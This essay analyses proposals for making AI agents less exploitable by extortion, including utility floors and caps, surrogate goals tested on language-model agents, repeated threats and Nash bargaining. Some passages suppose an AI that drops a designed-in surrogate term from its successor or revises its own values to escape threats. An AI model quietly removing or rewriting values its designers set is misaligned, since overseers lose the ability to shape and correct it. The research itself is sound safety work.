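The floor makes torment about a thousand times less effective as a threat and leaves the other two threats as they were.

Suppose everything the AI could hand over is worth 100 units. The next table shows the most a threatener could extract at different levels of credibility.

| Credibility | Ordinary loss | Extinction | Torment, no floor | Torment, with floor |
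|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1001 |

Like the cap on the forest, the floor reduces what a threatener can extract only when the threat's credibility is low enough, in this case below about 10%. Even then, a threatener who could torment humanity could probably also kill everyone, and could extract almost as much by threatening extinction as the floor lets them extract by threatening torment.

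In a note added to the proposal, Armstrong explained that he meant to make extremely terrible outcomes less likely and to reduce vulnerability to extortion only "slightly". When a commenter asked whether he was basically trying to escape Pascal's mugging, he agreed that he was trying to escape the extortion version of it. A floor reduces vulnerability more than slightly when the threats are as far-fetched as the mugger's.

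### Less reason to prepare the worst

A floor would mainly reduce the harm threateners do when they carry out their threats. Without the floor, a threatener with little credibility has a strong incentive to prepare for torment, because a threat of torment needs only a thousandth of the credibility that a threat of extinction needs. With the floor, torment adds only one unit to a threat already worth 1,000, so the threatener has almost no reason to prepare for it if doing so takes any extra effort. If the AI then refuses and the threatener follows through, the loss by humanity's own values is 1,000 units instead of a million.

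Under the flat version, a threatener neither gains nor loses by going below z, so he might do it out of carelessness or spite. U″ has the advantage of giving him a reason to stop at z − 1, because any lower outcome is a weaker threat.

These benefits require the threatener to know about the floor. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out that what the threatener threatens depends on what he believes the victim's utility function is, even if he is wrong. Suppose he has never heard of the floor and threatens torment with a credibility of 0.05%. The AI with the floor refuses to hand over the 1 unit he demands. Refusing is a mistake by the original values, as it was when Bob's designer made him mind ruin less, because the AI accepts an expected loss of 500 units to save 1.

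But if the AI would have refused anyway, perhaps because it has a policy of never giving in, the floor doesn't change its answer, and a threatener who switches from torment to extinction cuts the expected loss from 500 units to 0.5. So a floor is better suited to an agent that already refuses threats than to one that works out each reply from its critical risk.

### The asteroid and the pony

Most of the objections in the online discussion concerned where to put z. One commenter said the proposal amounted to guessing the worst that could happen and telling the AI to discount anything below that, which would require a lot of trust in the guess. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that the designers could estimate the likely losses and gains as they would for any other decision, and that the change would be rational if they were reasonably certain that extortion was the most likely cause of very low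 utility.

The commenter answered that the extreme tail of a distribution is very hard to estimate, and that Armstrong was forgetting how much was at stake. He imagined a blackmailer who wants a pony and can tamper with the AI's sensors. She points to a large asteroid on course for Earth and offers to reveal whether it is real in exchange for the pony. Her demands are bluffs 99% of the time, so the designer tells the AI to ignore any sign of an incoming asteroid. This denies the blackmailer her pony, but it also leaves nobody watching for a real asteroid.

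The commenter is right that relative frequency can't settle the matter. If handing over a pony loses 1 unit of utility and extinction loses 1,000, an AI that hands over a hundred ponies loses 100 units, while one that ignores asteroids loses 1,000 the one time the asteroid is real.

Armstrong replied that the asteroid was well above z, as was complete human extinction, and that he wasn't trying to deal with normal extortion. This answers the example, because a floor below extinction leaves the AI as worried about asteroids as before. (If the floor were set too high, the AI would stop caring about the asteroid, but it would still believe its sensors.) But Armstrong also concedes that the blackmailer gets her pony. If there is a 1% chance that the asteroid is real, finding out could be worth up to 10 units to an AI able to deflect it, and she is asking for 1.

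### Can things get that bad by themselves?

Armstrong's argument depends on outcomes below z being very unlikely unless somebody intends them. Another commenter called this "massively counter to my intuitions" and thought that natural circumstances often lead to the bottom of a utility function, with nobody to reason or trade with.

The answer was to consider an ethics that adds up everyone's welfare, on which someone can repeat any small harm many times. The commenter asked why that pointed to extortion rather than simple poverty. The reply was that somebody would be creating all those harms on purpose, using a fraction of the resources of the cosmos. The commenter then asked why many small harms should call for a different response from one large one.

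The AI compares total utility with the floor, z, so it doesn't matter whether a low total comes from one atrocity or a trillion minor hardships, or whether anyone intended the harm. Widespread poverty in a large enough civilisation could take the total below z.

Vast suffering might also arise without malice. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni divides s-risks, the risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, by cause. Powerful agents might inflict the suffering intentionally, it might be a side effect of pursuing some large goal, or it might come from processes that involve no agent. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, but adds that there is too little research to be sure. That guess supports Armstrong's view that such outcomes are rare, but leaves open whether any that occur would be deliberate.

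He could respond by lowering z, since his definition requires it to lie below anything that indifference can cause, but a lower floor gives less protection. If a catastrophe that nobody intended could reduce utility by 100,000 units, the floor has to be even lower, and a torment threat then needs a credibility of only about 1 in 100,000 to extract 1 unit, down from about 1 in 1,000.

Leaving the floor just below extinction has the same drawback as the trust's cap, which made the trust neglect lightning fires as well as arsonists. The AI would give up only about 0.1 units to remove a 0.01% chance of an accident as bad as torment.

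Armstrong argues that wrong values below z should hardly affect the AI's performance, because it will hardly ever be there. This leaves out gambles the AI might take while it is still above z. Suppose an asteroid will wipe out humanity unless the AI hands control of the planet to a second AI. The second AI might deflect the asteroid and leave everyone in peace, but otherwise it will torment them all. Without the floor, the first AI would need to be more than 99.9% sure of the good result before handing over control. With the floor, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough, because torment would count as only one unit worse than extinction.

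Such choices may be very rare. But in the example, the AI enters the region below z by its own decision, without being extorted, so the designers can't estimate the risk by considering only accidents and extortion.

### Would better values or a better decision theory do the job?

One commenter considered the whole approach a distraction. The commenter argued that designers should give the AI the right values, which would make it exactly as susceptible to extortion as was rational. If a hostile AI credibly threatened to destroy the universe, the commenter would want the friendly AI to prevent that, probably by cooperating.

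Armstrong's floor would seldom stop a threat from working. Destroying the universe is presumably a form of extinction, so it lies above z, and the AI would still give up everything it has in response to a torment threat with a credibility of 50%. When the demand is for 1 unit, the floor changes the AI's answer to a torment threat only if the threat's credibility is between one in a million and about one in a thousand.

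Within that range, the objection assumes that the threats don't depend on what the AI minds. If threateners choose their threats based on what the AI minds most, designers who care a great deal about torment may have reason to build an AI that minds it less. Whether they have that reason depends on how many threateners would change their threats in response.

Another objection was that a better decision theory would make the floor unnecessary. The designers could build into the AI whatever reasoning convinced Armstrong that the floor was a good idea, and the AI would then find a solution at least as good. Armstrong replied that nobody had such a theory yet, which was why he was coming up with hacks. This is a fair defence of the floor as a stopgap, but it gives no reason to keep the floor once somebody finds the theory.

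### An AI that can't identify the worst

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* goes further than Armstrong. It argues that an early AI shouldn't contain a description of human values detailed enough to identify fates worse than death. If an AI has such a description and its designers haven't made it immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the worst possible outcome. An error that reversed the sign of its utility function could also make the AI pursue that outcome.

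The people who label an AI's training examples could take a step in this direction by giving the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse. This would have the same effect on threats as a flat floor exactly at extinction, but the AI wouldn't need to learn how to rank the outcomes below the floor. To calculate max(U, U(z)), an AI may still need a full account of U, including the part below z, and U″ requires it to rank the outcomes there.

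A commenter on Arbital's page objected that if circumstances forced such an AI to choose between extinction and something worse, it wouldn't care which happened, and that it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. With the floor at 1,001, the AI would still prefer extinction, but by only one unit.

The same commenter suspected that the AI would change its values again, for the same reasons that led its designers to remove the worst outcomes. With torment removed, extinction is the most effective threat, so the AI would have a reason to stop minding extinction too. Armstrong's argument doesn't support this second change, because he justifies the cut-off by the rarity of natural routes below z, and there are many natural routes to extinction. An AI that cares about preventing extinction would see that it had to keep caring in order to prevent it.

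### A floor and a decoy

Baumann mentions Armstrong's cut-off as a way to reduce the size of threats, but leaves comparing it with his own proposal, a surrogate goal, to future research. A surrogate goal is an added aversion to something harmless, which threateners can target instead of what the agent originally cared about. His example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An agent that dreads the sphere as much as death may still hand over its money, but if it refuses, the threatener makes a sphere instead of killing it.

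Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, built language-model agents meant to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to a threat to spend it on hurting their owner. The threatener is just as likely to get what she wants, but the owner avoids the harm if the threat is carried out. By comparison, Armstrong's floor reduces how much low-credibility threats can extract, but a threatener can still inflict any harm up to extinction.

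Baumann also suggests having a surrogate goal take effect only when somebody makes a threat, so that it doesn't interfere with the agent's other decisions. Designers could try the same with a floor, applying it to torment that carries out a threat but not to accidental torment. This would answer much of the worry about natural disasters. However, the AI would have to tell threats from ordinary trade. Baumann considers this quite difficult, and the offer to sell news of an asteroid for a pony shows why.

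The two proposals could also help each other. Baumann worries that a threatener who wants the largest possible threat will threaten both the sphere and death. He therefore suggests an aversion that has no limit, for instance one that keeps growing with the size of the sphere, so that the threatener adds platinum rather than a death threat. A floor on the agent's total utility would make this unnecessary if a single sphere were enough to take the agent down to the floor, because adding a death threat would then gain the threatener nothing.

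## Can a threatener get round a cap?

A cap weakens only the threats it covers. A threatener can look for a harm the cap doesn't cover, wait until the victim has more to lose, threaten several capped goods together, or make another threat after each payment.

### Death and the loss of the future

One commenter on Armstrong's proposal compared it to making an agent unable to feel pain beyond a certain intensity. This would weaken threats of torture, but a threatener could still threaten to kill the agent. If the agent maximises its total utility over its lifetime, dying would make it lose all the utility it still expects, which may be far more than it would lose by giving in.

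Suppose an agent expects to live another 100 years, each worth 10 units, and a threatener demands something worth 5 units.

| Threat | Utility lost | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, no cap | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Torture, capped at 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Death | 1,000 | 0.5% |

The cap makes torture 200 times less effective as a threat. But the threatener can threaten death instead, and that threat needs to be only twice as credible as the torture threat had to be before the cap.

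A designer could also cap the loss from death. But if death never counted for more than 10 units, the agent would accept a 50% chance of dying in return for anything worth more than 5 units, the value it gets from six months of life.

The victim may also have future gains to lose. In the discussion of *Change utility, reduce extortion*, another commenter pointed out that the friendly AI's utility has no upper limit, so an extortionist could threaten to stop it from rising past some level without making anything worse than it is now: "An infinite stick is persuasive, but so is an infinite carrot." If the AI stands at 100 units and expects to reach 10,000, it would lose 9,900 units by being held at 100. A floor at 0 makes no difference, because the AI's utility would stay well above it.

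The commenter suggested a ceiling. With a ceiling at 200, the AI would lose only 100 units to the same threat. Armstrong replied that he would like an infinite carrot, and that a ceiling would almost guarantee never getting any utility above it. In this example, the AI would give up 9,800 units of growth to guard against a threat that nobody might ever make.

### Waiting until the victim has more to lose

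A commenter later suggested that if the AI's utility has a floor but no ceiling, the extortionist could let it rise very high and then threaten to take it all away. The floor is unchanged, but the AI has more to lose. The table assumes a floor at 0.

| Victim's utility | Critical risk of a demand worth 5 | Most a threat with 10% credibility can extract |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 5% | 10 |
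| 1,000 | 0.5% | 100 |

A threatener with 10% credibility can extract 100 units instead of 1 by waiting. The victim can still keep nine tenths of its utility in every row, so growing makes it a more attractive target but doesn't leave it worse off than if it had stayed small.

The threatener doesn't have to get richer for this to work. *Carrots vs. Sticks* points out that the largest reward a person can offer depends on his own wealth, while the largest punishment he can threaten depends on his target's wealth.

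Corrupt officials have a similar opportunity once a business has made investments it can't recover. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (1998) models officials who raise their demands at that point. If entrepreneurs can't choose their technology, the later demands don't distort their decisions to enter the market any further, because an official who wants them to enter asks for less at the start. The entrepreneurs have some protection because they can foresee the later demands and stay out.

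A ceiling protects a growing victim only if the victim stops growing when it reaches the ceiling. With a hard ceiling at 100, an AI that stops at 100 loses at most 10 units to a threat with 10% credibility. An AI that has reached 1,000 is worse off than it would be without the ceiling, because it values 1,000 units no more than 100. It would hand over 900 units at the faintest threat and another 10 at a credibility of 10%. By its original values it loses 910 units, whereas an AI with no ceiling would lose 100.

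The follow-up comment also described an AI that foresaw the threat and stopped growing just below the level that would trigger it. The reply was that the AI could do this without changing its values, by waiting at that level until it was sure the extortionist couldn't interfere. Waiting is seldom worthwhile against a single threat. If the AI can either stay safe at 99 units or grow to 1,000 and then face one threat, it does better to grow unless the threat will be more than about 90% credible, since it can pay the extortionist and keep the rest. The comment acknowledged that growth might also make the AI better able to resist.

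### Ten forests, ten caps

Suppose the trust now looks after ten forests and caps its loss from each at 10 units. An arsonist can threaten it with a loss of at most 10 units by targeting one forest, or 100 by targeting all ten. If the trust has 100 units in the bank and the threat is 50% credible, he can extract 5 units by threatening one forest and 50 by threatening them all. If the trust instead caps its total loss at 10 units, he can extract no more than 5, however many forests he threatens.

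The effect of separate caps also depends on how the designer divides up what is being capped. A cap of 100 units on a forest of 1,000 hectares, each worth 1 unit, cuts the largest possible threat from 1,000 units to 100. If the designer instead treats the forest as ten woods of 100 hectares, each with its own cap of 100 units, an arsonist who can burn them all can still threaten the full 1,000.

A cap on the total avoids both problems but makes the trust neglectful. Once one forest has burnt down, the trust is at its floor and would spend nothing to save the other nine from lightning. It would also rather take a 50% chance of losing all ten forests than a 51% chance of losing one.

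### Giving threats a harmless target

If capping one good leads threateners to target another, a designer might want to choose the new target. A surrogate goal is meant to provide one. In Baumann's example, the agent also dreads a 42.82-centimetre platinum sphere. Such spheres don't usually occur naturally, so dreading them hardly affects the agent's ordinary decisions.

Suppose the agent would lose 100 units of utility from either death or the sphere. A demand for 5 units then has a critical risk of 5/100, or 5%, whichever the threatener chooses. A cap shrinks the denominator, while a surrogate goal leaves it at 100 and replaces the threatened harm with a harmless event.

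Baumann wants the agent to concede exactly as often and as much as it did before adopting the surrogate goal. If the surrogate made threats more profitable, threateners would collect more. If it made threats less profitable, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it. This balance is difficult to get right because, for example, death threats are illegal but threatening to make platinum spheres is not, and advances in mining could make the spheres cheap. He suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does.

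Oesterheld and colleagues handled this in their language-model agents by matching the costs of the threats. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version it threatens to spend money spreading rumours about him, and in the other it threatens to burn the same sum.

The method they favour uses three separate prompts. The model first decides whether someone is threatening to burn money, then translates any such threat into the ordinary one, and finally answers the translated threat without seeing the original. Both this method and fine-tuning closely matched the models' usual responses. A single prompt explaining surrogate goals did much worse. In 1,216 further situations, where money might burn without any threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning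 changed them by about 9%.

These tests show that a model can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but not that a threatener would choose the harmless kind, since he has no reason to prefer it if the agent minds both equally. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. But if a threatener hasn't noticed the surrogate, the agent will then refuse him more often than its owner would like.

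### Shrinking the damage without changing the game

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve.

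| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't affect how either player should play. In both versions, a player does better to swerve if the other has more than a one-in-six chance of daring. Dividing an agent's utilities by a constant also doesn't change its choices, but it leaves the world just as bad, whereas here the outcomes themselves improve and a collision harms each player far less.

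The players achieve this by agreeing in advance to play a symbolic game and let its result decide what they really do. For example, if the first player "dares" and the second "swerves", the second makes a concession he would never have made in the original game, which gives the first player 8 and leaves the second with nothing. The first player then transfers 3 to the second. Such agreements have to bind both players, and a victim often can't make one with an extortionist. A surrogate goal requires a change only in the victim, though the threatener has to believe the change is real.

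### Would an agent keep its decoy?

Baumann credits Caspar Oesterheld with raising the idea in conversation and Yudkowsky with introducing it on Arbital, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. Yudkowsky imagined giving an AI humanity's true values plus a term that made somebody writing a particular long number on paper the worst possible event. An extortionist would then threaten to write the number. If an error reversed the sign of the AI's utility function, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which Yudkowsky considered no worse than filling it with paperclips.

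He thought the idea would fail. The AI would realise that the number was likely to appear only because its own utility function had singled it out, so it would leave that term out of any successor it built. As a possible fix, he suggested using an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep minding the event, and its designers would have to set the weights so that it made only a small effort to prevent it.

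Baumann thinks the problem may be solvable. The agent could commit itself to keeping its new values, perhaps by caring about keeping them. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses a whole policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment, so it wouldn't need to change its values. It would treat the sphere as a disaster if that were the best policy by its original values.

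He also quotes a suggestion of Armstrong's in which both ends of a bounded scale are good. One excellent outcome has a utility of 1, another has a utility of −1, and everything else has a utility of 0. The largest threat is then to bring about something excellent. But a death threat would still have considerable force against an AI that was confident of reaching the outcome worth 1, because killing everyone would reduce the AI's utility by 1, half as much as the largest threat would. Such an AI would also be indifferent between ordinary life and endless torment, since both have a utility of 0.

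### Why a limit on the decoy is dangerous

Suppose the agent can lose at most 100 units over the sphere, and a threatener demands 5 units. The agent thinks there is a 4% chance that he will carry out his threat. If he threatens only the sphere, the critical risk is 5%, so the agent refuses. If he threatens both the sphere and death, the agent could lose 200 units and the critical risk falls to 2.5%, so the agent gives in. The cap on the surrogate therefore puts the original goal back in danger.

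The unlimited aversion that Baumann suggests would prevent this. If that aversion grows in proportion to the volume of platinum, the same threatener can get his 5 units by threatening to make a platinum sphere 46.2 centimetres across, without mentioning death.

However, the threatener can also extract more than before by threatening to make a larger sphere. At 4% credibility, a death threat could extract at most 4 units, but a threat to make a sphere one metre across can extract 50. Pascal's mugger could demand everything by threatening to make a sphere the size of a galaxy. An unbounded surrogate goal therefore conflicts with the aim of leaving extraction unchanged, unless larger spheres are as hard to make, and to threaten believably, as equally large harms to the original goal.

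The alternative is a floor on total utility that a single sphere is enough to reach. This leads to the same neglect that the trust showed towards its nine remaining forests. Once somebody had made the sphere, the agent would no longer mind dying, because its utility could fall no further.

Threateners may also go back to threatening an original goal because more people share it. If each member of a family adopts a different surrogate, a threat to kill one of them frightens the whole family, but a threat to make one sphere frightens only one person. Baumann suggests linking surrogates to goals so that people with similar goals have similar surrogates, but he can't see how everyone would agree on such arbitrary objects.

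### Coming back for more

A threatener who has been paid can make the same threat again. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) describes a criminal who threatens to destroy a painting worth $100 unless its owner pays him $90. The owner pays, and the next day the criminal returns with the same threat. If the owner pays again, he will have spent $180 to save a $100 painting. A reward can't be reused this way, because whoever offers it has to hand it over when the other person complies. In a more extreme example, a dictator with a single bullet controls six billion people, since each of them would rather obey than be the one he shoots.

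A threatener can undo a cap's protection by repeating the threat. When the trust had one forest, a cap of 60 and 100 units in the bank, an arsonist with 50% credibility could extract 30 units. If he keeps coming back, he gets 30 on each of the next two visits and the last 10 on the fourth. He then has all 100 units, which he might have taken on his first visit if there had been no cap.

If the threat and the payment affect the same utility, as with Alice's threat to Bob's money, each payment leaves the victim with less to lose. If R is again the victim's distance from the worst outcome, the first threat can extract at most pR, which leaves (1 − p)R. The next can extract a fraction p of what remains, leaving (1 − p)²R. After n threats the victim has

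(1 − p)^n · R

The table shows the share of R that the threatener has taken by then.

| Credibility | 1 threat | 5 threats | 10 threats | 20 threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These shares don't depend on R, so a bound that only makes R smaller doesn't change them. Repeated threats also strengthen the case for staying small. The AI that grew from 99 units to 1,000 would have less than 99 left after giving in to 22 threats of 10% credibility.

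The calculation assumes that the threatener knows how much the victim will pay, that each payment wards off the current threat, and that the victim gains nothing between threats. It also assumes that every threat is as credible as the last. The last assumption is plausible, because a victim who always pays never finds out whether the threatener was bluffing.

The most important assumption is that the victim treats each threat separately. Suppose the threatener would respond to a refusal by either carrying out the threat or going away for good. Refusing the first threat at 10% credibility leaves the victim with 0.9R on average, while giving in ten times leaves it with 0.35R. If the victim sees the ten demands as one demand for 65% of its utility, its critical risk is 65%, so it refuses. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest likewise attribute the owner's loss of $180 to a failure to coordinate his own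 decisions on different days. They prove that when one threatener faces two people, his advantage disappears if the two can agree on a common strategy and compensate each other.

Foresight is less useful against ten unconnected threateners. A victim who refuses them all has a 35% chance of escaping and a 65% chance of the worst outcome. Its expected utility is 0.35R, the same as if it had paid. Refusing is better only if it discourages some of the later threats, and even then the victim has to accept the risk that one of the threateners will carry out the threat.

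In some cases, paying is worthwhile only because the threatener can make further demands. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who can't commit to acting if the victim refuses or to holding back if the victim pays. He can carry out the threat only once. If doing so would leave him worse off, he can't extract any money. If it would benefit him and the number of rounds is fixed, the victim pays nothing and he carries out the threat. Nothing would restrain him after a payment in the last round, so the victim wouldn't pay then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If there is no last round, the victim may keep paying indefinitely, and the threatener holds back because he expects the next payment.

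## How does a cap change what threateners prepare and settle for?

An arsonist who threatens to burn a forest has to acquire the means to do it, may lose something by burning it, and will often accept less than he first asked for rather than get nothing. A cap on what the victim can lose affects all of these calculations if the threatener knows about it.

### Baumann's three conditions

According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, extortion works well only if three ratios all favour the threatener. The table gives these ratios for a case where Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000, and carrying out the threat would cost her $500. The last column assumes Bob has the floor at $8,000 used earlier.

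| Ratio | Favours the threatener if | No floor | Floor at $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain if Bob pays / her loss if she punishes him | above 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's loss if he pays / his further loss if punished | below 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Harm to Bob / cost to Alice | above 1 | 20 | 4 |

Baumann thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to make extortion unworkable, and the floor brings Bob's ratio to the borderline. The floor doesn't directly affect the ratio of Alice's gain to her loss, which involves only her utilities, but it may force her to demand less. At 30% credibility, the most she can demand falls from $3,000 to $600, which reduces her gain from 6 times her possible loss to 1.2 times.

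The ratio of harm to cost divides one person's utility by another's, so it is meaningful only when both losses are measured in a common unit, such as money. Dividing all of Bob's utilities by 1,000 would reduce the ratio from 20 to 0.02 without weakening Alice's threat.

A victim can also make punishment more expensive for the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in reply, Alice's possible gain falls from 2 times her possible loss to 0.4 times. But Bob might not press it once his money is gone, since that would put him $1,000 in debt. With the floor, he wouldn't mind the debt, so even a slight wish to deter the next threatener would make him retaliate. This makes his counterthreat easier to believe, though I suspect the benefit is minor.

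### How much harm to prepare

Baumann leaves open how large a threat a threatener would choose. A larger threat makes the victim more willing to give in but takes more resources, so he expects that threateners won't always choose the largest threat they can make.

Suppose the arsonist has to pay 0.1 in advance for each unit of harm he prepares to do. His threat is 50% credible, the trust can hand over 100, and both sides measure everything in money. Each extra unit costs him 0.1 and lets him extract another 0.5, so he keeps preparing until the trust has nothing more to give or the cap stops further harm from counting.

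| Cap on the trust's loss | Harm prepared | Extracted | Cost of preparing | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 500 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The cap of 500 changes nothing, because the threatener never had a reason to prepare more than 200 units. The cap of 60 reduces both what he takes and what he is equipped to destroy. If something goes wrong and he carries out the threat, he burns 60 units' worth of forest instead of 200.

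Spending less on preparation also reduces waste, since neither side recovers what it spends. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) study such investments, which they call "guns". Guns may improve a party's position if talks fail, but buying them shrinks the total the parties can share.

A cap can prevent the threat altogether if the arsonist has a fixed cost, such as the risk of arrest. Suppose this cost is equivalent to 30, whatever the size of his threat. Without a cap he still makes a profit of 50, but with a cap of 60 he would lose 6, so he makes no threat. Any cap below 75 would deter him. The trust then keeps both its money and its forest, which is the best result a cap can bring.

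The same cap can matter more against a less credible threatener. At 1% credibility, a unit of harm brings in only 0.01, so nobody would pay 0.1 to prepare it. But if each unit cost only 0.001 to prepare, the arsonist would prepare 10,000 units, at a cost of 10, and take the trust's whole 100. The cap of 500 would then limit him to preparing 500 units and taking 5. Loose caps are therefore most useful against threateners who can multiply harm very cheaply.

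As with Armstrong's floor, these benefits depend on the threatener knowing about the cap. An arsonist who doesn't know about it will still prepare 200 units and demand 100, which the trust will refuse to pay.

### Nash's theory of bargaining

So far the threatener has made a demand that the victim can only accept or refuse. In practice the two may haggle. The victim has some bargaining power because a threatener who punishes him gets no money and also loses something by doing so. The standard theory of how such bargaining ends comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950).

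Nash considered two rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. His solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains in utility. In his example, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap belongings. The solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own utilities, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a product of only 56.

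Multiplying Bill's utilities by 1,000 turns these products into 60,000 and 56,000, so the same swap still has the larger product. Nash assumed that this kind of rescaling doesn't change the agreement, because utilities have no natural unit. He also assumed that the two wouldn't settle on an agreement if another were better for both, that they would gain equally in a symmetric situation, and that removing agreements they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.

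Only the product rule satisfies all these conditions. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No other agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of the original one would have a product above 1, the maximum. We can then add imaginary agreements until the whole set is symmetric, still with no total above 2. The two people would settle there on a gain of 1 each. That agreement is still available when the imaginary ones are removed, so they would settle on it in the real situation too.

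The first step of the proof rescales the utilities, so it needs the assumption that rescaling changes nothing. Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested Nash's assumptions on thirty pairs of subjects and found that they constantly violated this one, perhaps because they were trying to compare their utilities with each other's. But the assumption also applies when the money at stake changes, not just the units of utility. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, describe two people dividing 50 poker chips worth one cent each. If the chips become worth two cents to one of them, the assumption requires the same division of chips, even though that player now gets more money than before. People might object to that as unfair, but this doesn't show that they would respond to a change in the utility numbers alone, since nobody can see or spend those.

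### Bargaining under a threat

Nash's 1950 paper ruled out threats by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to include them. Each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. The two then bargain as before, but measure their gains from the outcome in which both carry out their threats.

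Suppose that burning the forest would cost the trust 100 and the arsonist 20, and that the trust pays him x to prevent it. Compared with a breakdown, the trust gains 100 − x and he gains x + 20. The product

(100 − x) × (x + 20)

is largest when the two gains are equal, because they always add up to 120. The payment is therefore

x = (100 − 20)/2 = 40

and each side is 60 better off than if the talks had failed. An arsonist who was certain to act, and could make a final demand, would get almost 100. He gets less here because he also wants to avoid a breakdown.

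| Change to the trust's utility function | Payment |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Divide everything by 1,000 | 40 |
| Cap the loss of the forest at 60 | 20 |
| Cap the loss of the forest at 20 | 0 |

Dividing all the trust's utilities by 1,000 divides every product by 1,000, so the same payment is still best. A cap on the forest's utility reduces the trust's loss without changing how much it values money, so each unit of reduction lowers the payment by half a unit. At a loss of 20, the fire is no worse for the trust than starting it is for the arsonist, and he gets nothing.

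As with final demands, a cap can be too high to matter. If the forest were worth a million and the trust had 100 in the bank, the arsonist would take all 100, and a cap would save the trust money only if it were below 220.

This result also explains Baumann's ratio of harm to cost. He considers a version of Alice's button that would destroy all of her money along with all of Bob's, and finds it plausible that extortion would fail, "even though there seems to be no fundamental obstacle". On Nash's theory, the obstacle is that Alice would be just as anxious for a deal as Bob, so the payment would be half of 10,000 − 10,000, or nothing. For two parties who value money linearly, the threatener gets a payment only if the ratio is above 1. (With the original button, the payment would be $4,750, far more than the $1,000 Alice asks for.)

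Raising the threatener's costs therefore lowers the payment just as capping the victim's loss does. If burning the forest cost the arsonist 60 instead of 20, the payment would be 20, the same as under a cap of 60. Baumann suggests one way to raise these costs, which is for people to share more of each other's values, so that a threat also hurts the person who makes it. If the arsonist cared a little about the forest, the threat would be weaker, and the trust would still call the fire brigade when lightning started a fire.

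Nash's theory assumes that the arsonist will burn the forest if the talks fail, although he would lose 20 and gain nothing by doing it. If both sides think he is only 50% likely to do it, their expected losses from a breakdown are half as large, and so is the payment. Abreu and Pearce extend the theory to two players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting.

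The essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* suggests measuring each side's gains from a different starting point, which is what would happen if bargaining broke down and both sides did the best they could for themselves instead of trying to hurt each other. The arsonist would then leave the forest alone, and the trust would owe him nothing, even without a cap. This would be better than a cap if threateners accepted it, but an arsonist has little reason to. One who enjoyed fires could also still demand payment under this rule, since burning the forest would be the best he could do for himself.

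### A victim whose utility curve bends

A ceiling on utility affects bargaining quite differently from a cap on a forest. Suppose the victim is a man who owns $100 and will lose all of it if the talks fail, while the threatener will lose $20. If the victim values money linearly, he pays $40. If he has the CARA function with α at 0.05, the payment has to maximise

(1 − e^(−0.05(100 − x))) × (x + 20)

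and he pays about $66.50. With α at 0.01 he would pay about $48, and with α at 0.1 about $76.

At a payment of $40, another dollar would increase the threatener's gain by 1.7% but reduce the victim's by less than 0.3%, because the victim's utility curve is almost flat at $60. The product of the two gains therefore keeps rising as he pays more, until another dollar would raise the threatener's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the victim's.

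Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general result of this kind in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it: if one bargainer is more risk-averse than another at every level of wealth, the less risk-averse one gets better terms against any given opponent. This holds for both Nash's solution and the rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The result agrees with what the critical risk showed about concave functions, but it doesn't require the threatener to make a final demand.

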